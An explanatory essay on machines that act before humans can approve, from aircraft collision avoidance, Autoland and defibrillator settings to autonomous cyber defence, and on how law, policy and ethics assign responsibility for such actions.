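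Hobbs and colleagues explain the underlying calculation with a car driving towards a wall. If the car is at distance *d*, travelling at speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*, it can still stop in time as long as

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose ordinary drivers start braking 50 metres from an obstacle. A system that brakes at 26 metres will stop the car in time without interrupting a driver who was going to brake normally. It doesn't need to know whether the driver is asleep, because anyone who meant to stop would have braked by then.

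The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) never checks whether the pilot is conscious. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot it saved was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system pulled his aircraft up a split second before impact. It would have done the same whether he had fainted, misjudged his height or concentrated too hard on the target.

This works only if the machine can respond more sharply than a person normally would. If the car's brakes were half as strong, it would need 50 metres to stop, and the system would have to act just when ordinary drivers start braking. Large aircraft have this problem because they can't pull up as hard as a fighter. The US Air Force has tested ground-collision avoidance for transports and bombers, but these systems have to act earlier, when the pilot may still be about to pull up.

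The history of Auto GCAS also supports the argument that forbidding a machine to act can lead to deaths. Airman Magazine reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the crash data and found them unusable, because nobody had compared the number of deaths with the hours flown. When he did so, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults. The Air Force didn't begin installing the system until 11 years after his review. The system would probably have prevented some of the 24 deaths in Fabara's count, but it couldn't have prevented them all, because it needs digital flight computers that not every F-16 had.

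### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland serves light aircraft that often carry only one pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger who can't fly can press a button and the aircraft will land itself. Autoland can also start on its own, for example when the pilot has not touched the controls for some time. When cabin pressure is low, which can leave a pilot confused or unconscious from lack of oxygen, a related Garmin feature brings the aircraft down to thicker air. If that feature stays on long enough, Autoland starts, according to The Air Current.

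Autoland has much broader authority than Auto GCAS. It picks an airport, flies there, reports its actions to air traffic controllers by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it at any time by disengaging the autopilot.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland started by itself, and they decided to leave it on. It landed the plane safely at an airport near Denver.

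Neither pilot was incapacitated, as AIN reported in *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, got this wrong. The aircraft's automated radio calls had announced "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. Controllers could not easily find out that this was false because they had lost contact with the pilots, as ABC News reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025).

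The operator said the system "automatically engaged exactly as designed". This is consistent with the false announcement, because the system had measured cabin pressure, not whether anyone was conscious. The flight is therefore good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot.

The mistaken inference did little harm because the pilots could have taken back control and the automatic landing went well. In effect, they were on the loop for the rest of the flight. But letting pilots cancel is also risky, because a pilot short of oxygen may feel fine and switch the system off, much as a concussed medic may insist on giving orders.

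### Choosing when to shock a heart

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a small device under the skin that monitors the heart through a wire. If the heart starts beating dangerously fast, the device can try to restore a normal rhythm with a short burst of rapid pacing or a strong electric shock. A patient with one of the most dangerous rhythms can faint within seconds and soon die, so there is no time for anyone to approve the treatment. Instead, doctors set limits in advance by choosing the heart rate above which the device acts and how long the fast rhythm must last first. They can change these settings later, and holding a magnet over the device normally suspends shocks.

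The most common mistake is to treat a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper part of the heart as a deadly one from the lower part. Such rhythms caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in an earlier trial, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Patients who received inappropriate shocks were twice as likely to die. The shocks may have damaged their hearts, but patients with weaker hearts may also have been more likely to receive them.

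Doctors used to accept these mistakes because they thought only very fast treatment would prevent sudden death, as *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains. So they set low heart-rate thresholds and short delays. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested this reasoning by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups with different settings. The table shows how long the device waited before treating each heart rate, in beats per minute, and what happened to the patients over an average of 1.4 years.

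| Group | 170–199 beats | 200–249 beats | 250 beats or more | Had inappropriate treatment | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

The devices could do the same things in all three groups, and only the limits differed. Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate settings cut the risk of inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. The reduction in inappropriate treatment, much of which was pacing, is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on deaths is less certain, because only 71 patients died in the trial. In the delayed group, the reduction in deaths narrowly missed the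 usual standard for statistical significance.

Other studies found similar results. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in the PREPARE study, less aggressive settings reduced the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17% to 9%, without causing more fainting from abnormal rhythms. In the randomised ADVANCE III trial, a longer detection period also reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

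Waiting helps partly because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Under the delayed settings, the device waited a minute before treating a moderately fast rhythm but only 2.5 seconds before treating the fastest, because that rhythm is the least likely to stop by itself and the most likely to be fatal.

Higher thresholds can leave slower abnormal rhythms untreated. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats per minute. Only 2% a year received inappropriate treatment, but 1.9% had symptoms from untreated slower rhythms. The researchers attributed no deaths to the settings.

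A limit that works well for one device may also do little for another. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber*, a later reanalysis of data from the OPTION trial, reports that a threshold of 200 instead of 170 would have spared some patients inappropriate shocks if their device sensed one chamber of the heart, but made no difference with devices that sensed two. Because it is a reanalysis, it is weaker evidence than MADIT-RIT, but it is still a reason for an organisation to test a borrowed threshold on its own equipment.

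### One pilot awake and one asleep

Large airliners need two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more during the cruise on long flights, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this. Their main concerns were detecting incapacity, the loss of a second pilot to check decisions, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken. AIN reported in *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) that EASA said in June 2025 it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend the change.

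The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the monitoring systems they planned to use. The finding therefore means that there is not yet a case for safety, but a better system could still provide one.

A pilot who has a seizure is obviously and totally incapacitated, but one who is exhausted or slightly short of oxygen may still answer the radio while making poor decisions. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, compared ways to detect both kinds of incapacity and found no single instrument that could detect both.

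| Method | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second pilot | Strange answers, closed eyes, wrong actions | Can take minutes to notice subtle incapacity |
| Heart sensor | A missing or abnormal heartbeat | Movement and talking disturb the signal |
| Eye tracker | Long blinks, closed eyes, staring | Sunglasses, poor light and head movements interfere |
| Brain sensor | Drowsiness or sleep | Uncomfortable, and open to electrical interference |
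| Activity monitor | No use of the controls for a set time | A healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods |
| Dead man's switch | The operator stops pressing it | Some operators press it out of habit when barely alert |
| Visits by cabin crew | No response or visible drowsiness | May come up to 15 minutes late and miss subtle signs |

An unconscious person can also keep a dead man's switch pressed. Seven people died in a rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, in 2003 after the driver became incapacitated and the foot pedal that should have stopped the train stayed down.

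Making a sensor that monitors a pilot more sensitive produces more false alarms, and making it more selective delays the warning. Roelen and colleagues write that a pilot may have to be asleep, or dead, for several minutes before software can reliably detect it. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A second pilot can also ask a question and judge the answer, and airlines teach pilots to suspect incapacity if a colleague fails to respond properly to two messages.

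### How many cases a detector can miss

Roelen and colleagues would allow a monitoring system to miss an incapacitated pilot at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots become incapacitated at a rate *r* per hour and the system misses a share *m* of cases, the requirement is

*r* × *m* ≤ 1 / 100,000

A system can easily meet this requirement for sudden and complete incapacity. Roelen and colleagues put the rate of such incapacity at no more than about one per million hours for pilots aged 55 to 64, so even a system that missed every case would comply. The requirement is much harder to meet for subtle incapacity. In their survey of 6,300 pilots, respondents reported taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once every 1,667 hours. At that rate, the system could miss only one case in 60.

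The survey rate is probably too high, because the pilots were recalling whole careers and the questionnaire did not define subtle incapacity. Pilots also reported total incapacity about once every 10,000 hours, more than 200 times the rate of medical incapacity in an older American study. Many evidently counted colleagues who had fallen asleep, since fatigue was the cause they mentioned most often. But even if the rate of subtle incapacity were ten times lower, the system would still have to detect at least five cases in six, and the sensors in the table are worst at detecting these cases.

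Flying alone may also make incapacity more common. In a simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

### The person who has just woken up

If the pilot at the controls collapses, the sleeping pilot has to take over. But people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking (sleep inertia), and they tend to overestimate how well they have recovered. Zon and Roelen would keep the newly woken pilot out of decisions until the inertia passes, although they doubt that pilots would obey a fixed waiting period in an emergency.

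The experiments did not show how much this would matter. Crews dealt with a simulated engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. In another experiment, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for an emergency landing. The crew caught the mistake only when the other pilot returned.

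Sleep inertia matters for security teams too. An analyst woken by an alert at three in the morning may acknowledge it within five minutes and still judge it badly. The software could first present her with a simple, reversible decision, such as whether to keep a server offline for another half-hour, and leave harder decisions, such as restoring data, until she is fully awake or a colleague can check them.

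### What carries over to networks and casualties

The takeover systems in aircraft and patients have a narrow task, a trigger that a machine can measure, no opponent trying to fool them, and a known safe state to aim for. Cyber defence and triage each include some tasks that share most of these advantages and others that share almost none.

| Task | Narrow? | Measurable trigger | Opponent? | Known safe state |
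|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull up a jet | Yes | Predicted collision | Rarely | A wings-level climb |
| Land a light aircraft | Fairly | Button, cabin pressure or inactivity | No | Stopped on a runway |
| Correct a heart rhythm | Yes | Heart rate and duration | No | A normal rhythm |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes | Rapid encryption of files | Yes | Offline until someone checks it |
| Defend a whole hospital network | No | Only for some attacks | Yes | None that suits every ward |
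| Tell a soldier to apply a tourniquet | Yes | Heavy bleeding from a limb, if someone sees it | No | Bleeding stopped, but only for about two hours |
| Rank five casualties | No | None that settles the order | No | None |

Isolating a laptop is better suited to automatic action than defending a network, and giving first-aid instructions is better suited to it than ranking casualties. For the harder tasks, a safe fallback may do no more than give a person time to decide.

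Acting at the last moment could work for some cyber attacks. A company can plant decoy files that no employee has reason to open. If a program starts encrypting them, an attack is very likely under way and there is little point in waiting for an analyst. Security software can isolate the laptop without working out whether the analyst is asleep, is busy or has missed the alert. Some files will still be lost, because encryption has already begun by then. Quiet data theft has no comparable last moment, because each stolen record does a little more harm.

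The hardest difference to design around is that security software faces an opponent who can adapt to it. An intruder who knows that the software tolerates slow encryption for a minute can encrypt slowly, pause and start again, whereas a heart doesn't learn its defibrillator's threshold and beat just below it. Security software could count suspicious activity over several hours as well as over a minute, although this would also catch more harmless programs.

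Security companies could still copy the method of MADIT-RIT. The doctors who favoured fast treatment also had a plausible argument, and only the trial showed how much harm their settings were doing. A security company with thousands of customers could randomly assign those who agree to different limits, such as isolating a laptop after one warning sign or after two, and count mistaken isolations and losses from attacks in each group. Mistaken isolations are common enough to give an answer fairly soon, but serious attacks are rare, so measuring those losses would take many customers or several years.

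## Who answers for an action no person chose

An implanted defibrillator can shock a heart in no danger. Nobody chose that shock, but a doctor chose the heart rate and delay that triggered it, and a manufacturer designed the software that misread the rhythm. Explaining the shock requires examining these decisions, which people made months or years earlier.

The same is true when a hospital lets its defensive software act alone. Suppose the software mistakes an approved migration for ransomware at three in the morning and isolates the server that holds the drug charts. A nurse who can't see the charts gives a patient a dose he has already had, which seriously harms him. Since nobody approved the isolation, the inquiry has to look at the manager who signed the limits, the IT staff who arranged the migration, the vendor that built the detector and the executives who decided to run the software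 with no analyst on duty.

The analyst on call may be blamed for an action the system took on its own. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system despite having little control over it. If a hospital's system mistakenly cuts a device off from the network and this does harm within a minute, the hospital can't fairly blame the analyst for failing to reverse it, since analysts rarely respond that fast.

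### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper in a Canadian policy series, the Balsillie Papers, call the underlying problem the "governance latency gap". It arises when a system can only operate safely by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for its actions. They argue that most rules on AI and cyber security rest on four assumptions that then fail:

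| Assumption | What happens when the software acts alone |
|---|---|
| A person makes an accountable decision | Designers, vendors, operators and owners each made part of it beforehand |
| People escalate a response step by step | The software blocks or reroutes traffic before anyone has warned those affected |
| People can follow the reasoning as the decision is made | Investigators reconstruct it afterwards from logs |
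| Effects stay within one jurisdiction | Containment in one country may disrupt systems in another |

One example is an electricity substation where defensive software monitors the network that operators use to control the equipment. The software detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines. Within milliseconds, it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It needs a person's authorisation to change the relays' settings or operate physical switches. Even so, one of the blocked addresses might belong to a grid operator in a neighbouring country, and no one at the utility would have decided to cut that operator off.

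The scenario is invented, and Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully autonomous defenders like this as largely conceptual or at an early stage. But power grids have long relied on simpler machines that act before anyone can approve their actions. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded transmission line as if the line had a fault. Within minutes, other relays disconnected lines and power stations across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

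Nobody approved those disconnections, but a joint American and Canadian task force traced the blackout largely to earlier human failures, such as an Ohio utility not trimming the trees near its lines. The investigation took longer because the clocks on many recorders disagreed, and the task force recommended synchronising them. Investigators can therefore establish responsibility for actions that nobody approved, even across a border, if the records are good enough. An AI system may be harder to investigate than a relay, which follows a fixed rule.

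Yazdinejad and colleagues would have each operator declare an "autonomy envelope" listing the permitted actions, protected equipment, time limits and safe fallbacks. The software would also have to stop acting freely and refer to a person if

*t* > *T*, or *c* < τ<sub>C</sub>, or *r* > τ<sub>R</sub>, or *x* > τ<sub>X</sub>

Here *c* is the software's confidence, *r* the risk and *x* the likely effect on other organisations. *t* has no stated definition, but is presumably how long the software has been acting alone. *T* and the three τ values are thresholds people choose in advance.

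This rule doesn't close the gap for the fastest attacks. If blocking the neighbouring operator's address exceeds τ<sub>X</sub>, the software has to ask for permission, but nobody can answer within milliseconds. The software would have to switch to a mode with less authority, which Yazdinejad and colleagues allow. The utility would have decided in advance to let some attacks continue rather than risk disrupting its neighbour, and whoever set the threshold should have to defend that choice.

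### Rules that mostly miss these systems

The best-known American rule on military autonomy does not cover cyber defence software or triage tablets. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. However, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

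The directive makes it fairly clear who answers for the decision to use the weapons it does cover. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended environment requires new approval. A hospital could similarly have a named executive sign the limits on its defensive software, and sign again after a major update to the model.

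The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the latest public version still excludes cyberspace. When the department kept that exclusion in 2023, a Pentagon official explained that other policies govern cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

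Trump's order also requires AI systems in the field to be controllable and to preserve clear lines of accountability (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon's planned revision of its autonomous weapons policy could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A bill that a Senate committee approved in June would make humans ultimately responsible by law (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). None of this settles how to divide responsibility between an operator who had no time to intervene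 and the commander who set the limits.

British policy is much broader. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers both network defence and triage. It requires meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which under the ministry's 2022 policy can mean setting a weapon's limits in advance. Defence organisations also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. But the ministry says the document is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how to do so. A British commander may therefore use a system before all the required safeguards exist.

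Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but a high-risk system that runs all night when nobody can intervene would be hard to reconcile with it.

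The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Most corporate cyber defence also falls outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but according to its preamble, components intended solely for cyber security do not count. The list also includes systems that triage patients in civilian emergency care.

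These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's cyber defence | No | Only in a UK defence project | Usually not |
| Defence of a military network | No | Yes, for UK forces | No, if exclusively military |
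| Battlefield triage | No | Yes, for UK forces | No, if exclusively military |

If a manufacturer also sold the patrol's triage tablet to civilian ambulance services, the civilian version could fall under Article 14 while the army's did not.

A hospital in the EU still has to answer under other laws. The NIS2 directive on cyber security requires the directors of larger hospitals to approve and oversee security measures, and allows them to be held liable. New product liability rules will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient injured by defective software may be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence, but would generally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. The hospital's contract with the vendor may determine which of them bears other losses, such as those from cancelled operations.

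### When the response crosses a border

Suppose an attacker hijacks the appointment server of a clinic in Portugal and uses it to attack a British army network. The army's defensive software could block the clinic's traffic at the army's firewall, which would rarely raise a serious legal problem because the army is only refusing traffic to its own network. But if the software broke into the clinic's server and shut it down, it would disrupt medical care in a country that had done nothing wrong.

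Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that international rules on sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent, which is missing when software responds automatically. This probably overstates the difficulty for armed forces. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely use, attribute the conduct of a state's armed forces to that state. The articles contain no general requirement of intent, although particular rules may. The UK could not avoid responsibility by showing that no officer had chosen the clinic.

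The UK would find it harder to justify what the software did. A state may sometimes take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate and directed at the state responsible. Portugal hasn't broken the law merely because a criminal misused a computer there, and the address of the traffic alone doesn't show whether Portugal is responsible. A government that wrongly blames another state takes countermeasures at its own risk.

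The UK could instead plead necessity, which doesn't require Portugal to have done anything wrong. But it would have to show that shutting down the clinic's server was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that the shutdown did not seriously harm an essential interest of Portugal's. If blocking the traffic at the army's firewall would have worked, the plea would fail.

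Governments also disagree about when such an action is unlawful. The UK does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that forbids cyber operations, while France does. Shutting down the server for an hour might therefore be lawful on the British view and unlawful on the French one. A programmer can't write a limit that precisely follows international law while governments disagree about what it requires.

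A private company's actions are not normally attributable to its government unless officials direct or control them. The company's managers may still face criminal charges, because accessing someone else's computer without permission is a crime in the UK and many other countries, even to stop an attack. Saying that the software acted automatically would be a poor defence for a manager who had authorised it to gain that access.

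Kott's proposed rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer would avoid most of these problems, but not those involving shared systems such as interconnected power grids. Yazdinejad and colleagues want neighbouring operators to agree in advance which automatic actions are acceptable and how to notify one another. Such an agreement would also help people interpret an unexpected disconnection, which a government might otherwise mistake for an attack during a crisis.

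### A proposed safe harbour

Whether investigators can establish responsibility depends a great deal on the preparations people made before the mistake. Kang and colleagues include a scheme for this in SecODD, their proposed framework for autonomous cyber defence. For each organisation involved, it records a role, what the organisation has authority to do, its duties and the evidence it must keep. Their examples include:

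| Role | Authority | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the software | Suspend it or put it in a safe state | Write the limits, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides | Versions of the limits, response times, records of drills |
| AI vendor | Issue urgent updates, withdraw playbooks | Test the software within its limits, disclose known weaknesses | Model versions, test reports, update records |
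| Outside security provider | Hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, help investigators | Escalation logs, incident reports |

After a mistake, investigators would use this evidence to find which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. In the migration example, Kang and colleagues fault both the company and the supplier, whose detector was too sensitive to changes in the data. They also fault the infrastructure provider for the way it delivered logs, although they rate the evidence as sufficiently complete in their audit of the example.

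They also propose a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" with seven conditions, all of which an organisation must meet:

1. It declares numbered versions of its limits, including a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers attack the system and run it in shadow mode, in which it proposes actions without carrying them out.
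4. The logs reveal any tampering.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. It has more than one way to override the system, and regularly rehearses overriding it and undoing its actions.
7. It reports incidents to an official registry in stages, at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

This safe harbour is only a proposal, and Kang and colleagues write that it is not statutory and offers no automatic immunity. A safe harbour is normally a legal rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions, but a hospital could meet all seven conditions here and still lose in court. Its records might still help it show that it had taken reasonable care.

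Kang and colleagues also suggest a measure of how far the organisation using the software should answer for a particular action:

*L* = α*B* + β(1 − *P*) + γ*F*

*B* is 1 if the action was outside the limits and 0 otherwise. *P* is the intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person overrides the action in time. *F* is 1 if the organisation materially failed any of the seven conditions. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher *L* means the organisation has more to answer for. Kang and colleagues intend the measure to organise an inquiry, not to calculate damages.

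The false isolation of the drug-chart server shows a serious weakness in the measure. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a night-time override has a 20% chance of coming in time. One hospital's limits forbade isolating a server during a migration, but the software did so because of a fault. The hospital met all seven conditions, so its score is

*L* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74

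A second hospital never thought about migrations and let its software isolate any server at any time. Read literally, the measure counts the same isolation as within the limits this hospital set, so the hospital scores only 0.24. Even if investigators decided that it had failed one of the seven conditions, its score would rise only to 0.44, and the more careless hospital would appear less responsible.

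Kang and colleagues count the action in their migration example as outside the limits because the limits omitted the migration. This gives a more sensible result, but investigators must decide afterwards which omissions count. They would do better to judge separately whether the limits were reasonable and whether the software stayed within them.

The override term also gives the hospital a bad incentive. It could lower its score by switching the software off at night, when *P* is lowest, but that is when intruders launch most ransomware. A low *P* should count against a hospital that could have paid for a night shift, but much less when the attack was too fast for anyone to respond.

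### Blame for a risk and blame for a harm

Supporters of limits set in advance argue that people can be responsible for a risk without choosing the particular harm that results. A transport manager who sends out a lorry with worn brakes is responsible if it hits someone, although he did not choose the victim. Similarly, suppose a hospital manager learns that the hospital's software isolates 40 servers a year, 5% of them by mistake. If she approves the software's limits, she accepts about two mistaken isolations a year and should be able to explain why preventing attacks justifies them.

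The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict or control what it will do, neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned of possible mistakes, or a commander who could not control the weapon's choice of target, and that a machine can't be meaningfully punished. Because he thought somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

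In the earlier case, a hospital moved its drug charts without updating the limits. That case has no such gap, because whoever ran the move should have checked the limits. If the hospital never gave anyone that job, its executives should answer for the omission.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations each contribute a little. Suppose the software isolates a server only when its confidence that an attack is under way reaches 80%. For a migration like this one, that figure used to be 70%. A vendor's update raised it to 76%, and a new data feed from the hospital's security provider raised it to 82%. Neither change alone would have caused the isolation, and each company tested its own change properly. The hospital can largely prevent this gap in responsibility by making one person responsible for testing the whole system after every change. That person must also have the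 power to delay an update, or she will be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

Finally, suppose everyone did their job well. The limits were sensible and well tested, the change calendar was up to date, and the software found two independent signs of ransomware. Both signs came from an unusual fault in a backup program, and a patient died because the ward lost his drug chart. The manager accepted a small risk for good reasons, so it would be unfair to treat her as though her carelessness had killed him.

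Supporters of limits can reply that medicine already has deaths for which nobody deserves blame, such as when a doctor correctly prescribes a drug and the patient has an unforeseeable reaction. The critics' best answer is that the doctor at least considered that patient, while nobody at the hospital considered whether this ward could manage without its charts at that moment. This objection is strong if the hospital could have had an analyst ring the ward but wanted to save her salary. It is much weaker if no analyst could have responded in time, because then nobody could have judged the patient's case individually anyway.

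The patient's family can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Kang and colleagues draw on several laws, including the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer generally pays the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar scheme for defensive software would spare the family from working out whether the hospital, vendor or security provider made the mistake.

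Money would not resolve Sparrow's objection, which is about whether anyone can justly be held responsible for a death. It would also leave the family without an explanation of why the hospital had let software disconnect a ward. The manager who signed the limits could tell them what she knew, why she accepted the risk and whether she would sign the same limits again.
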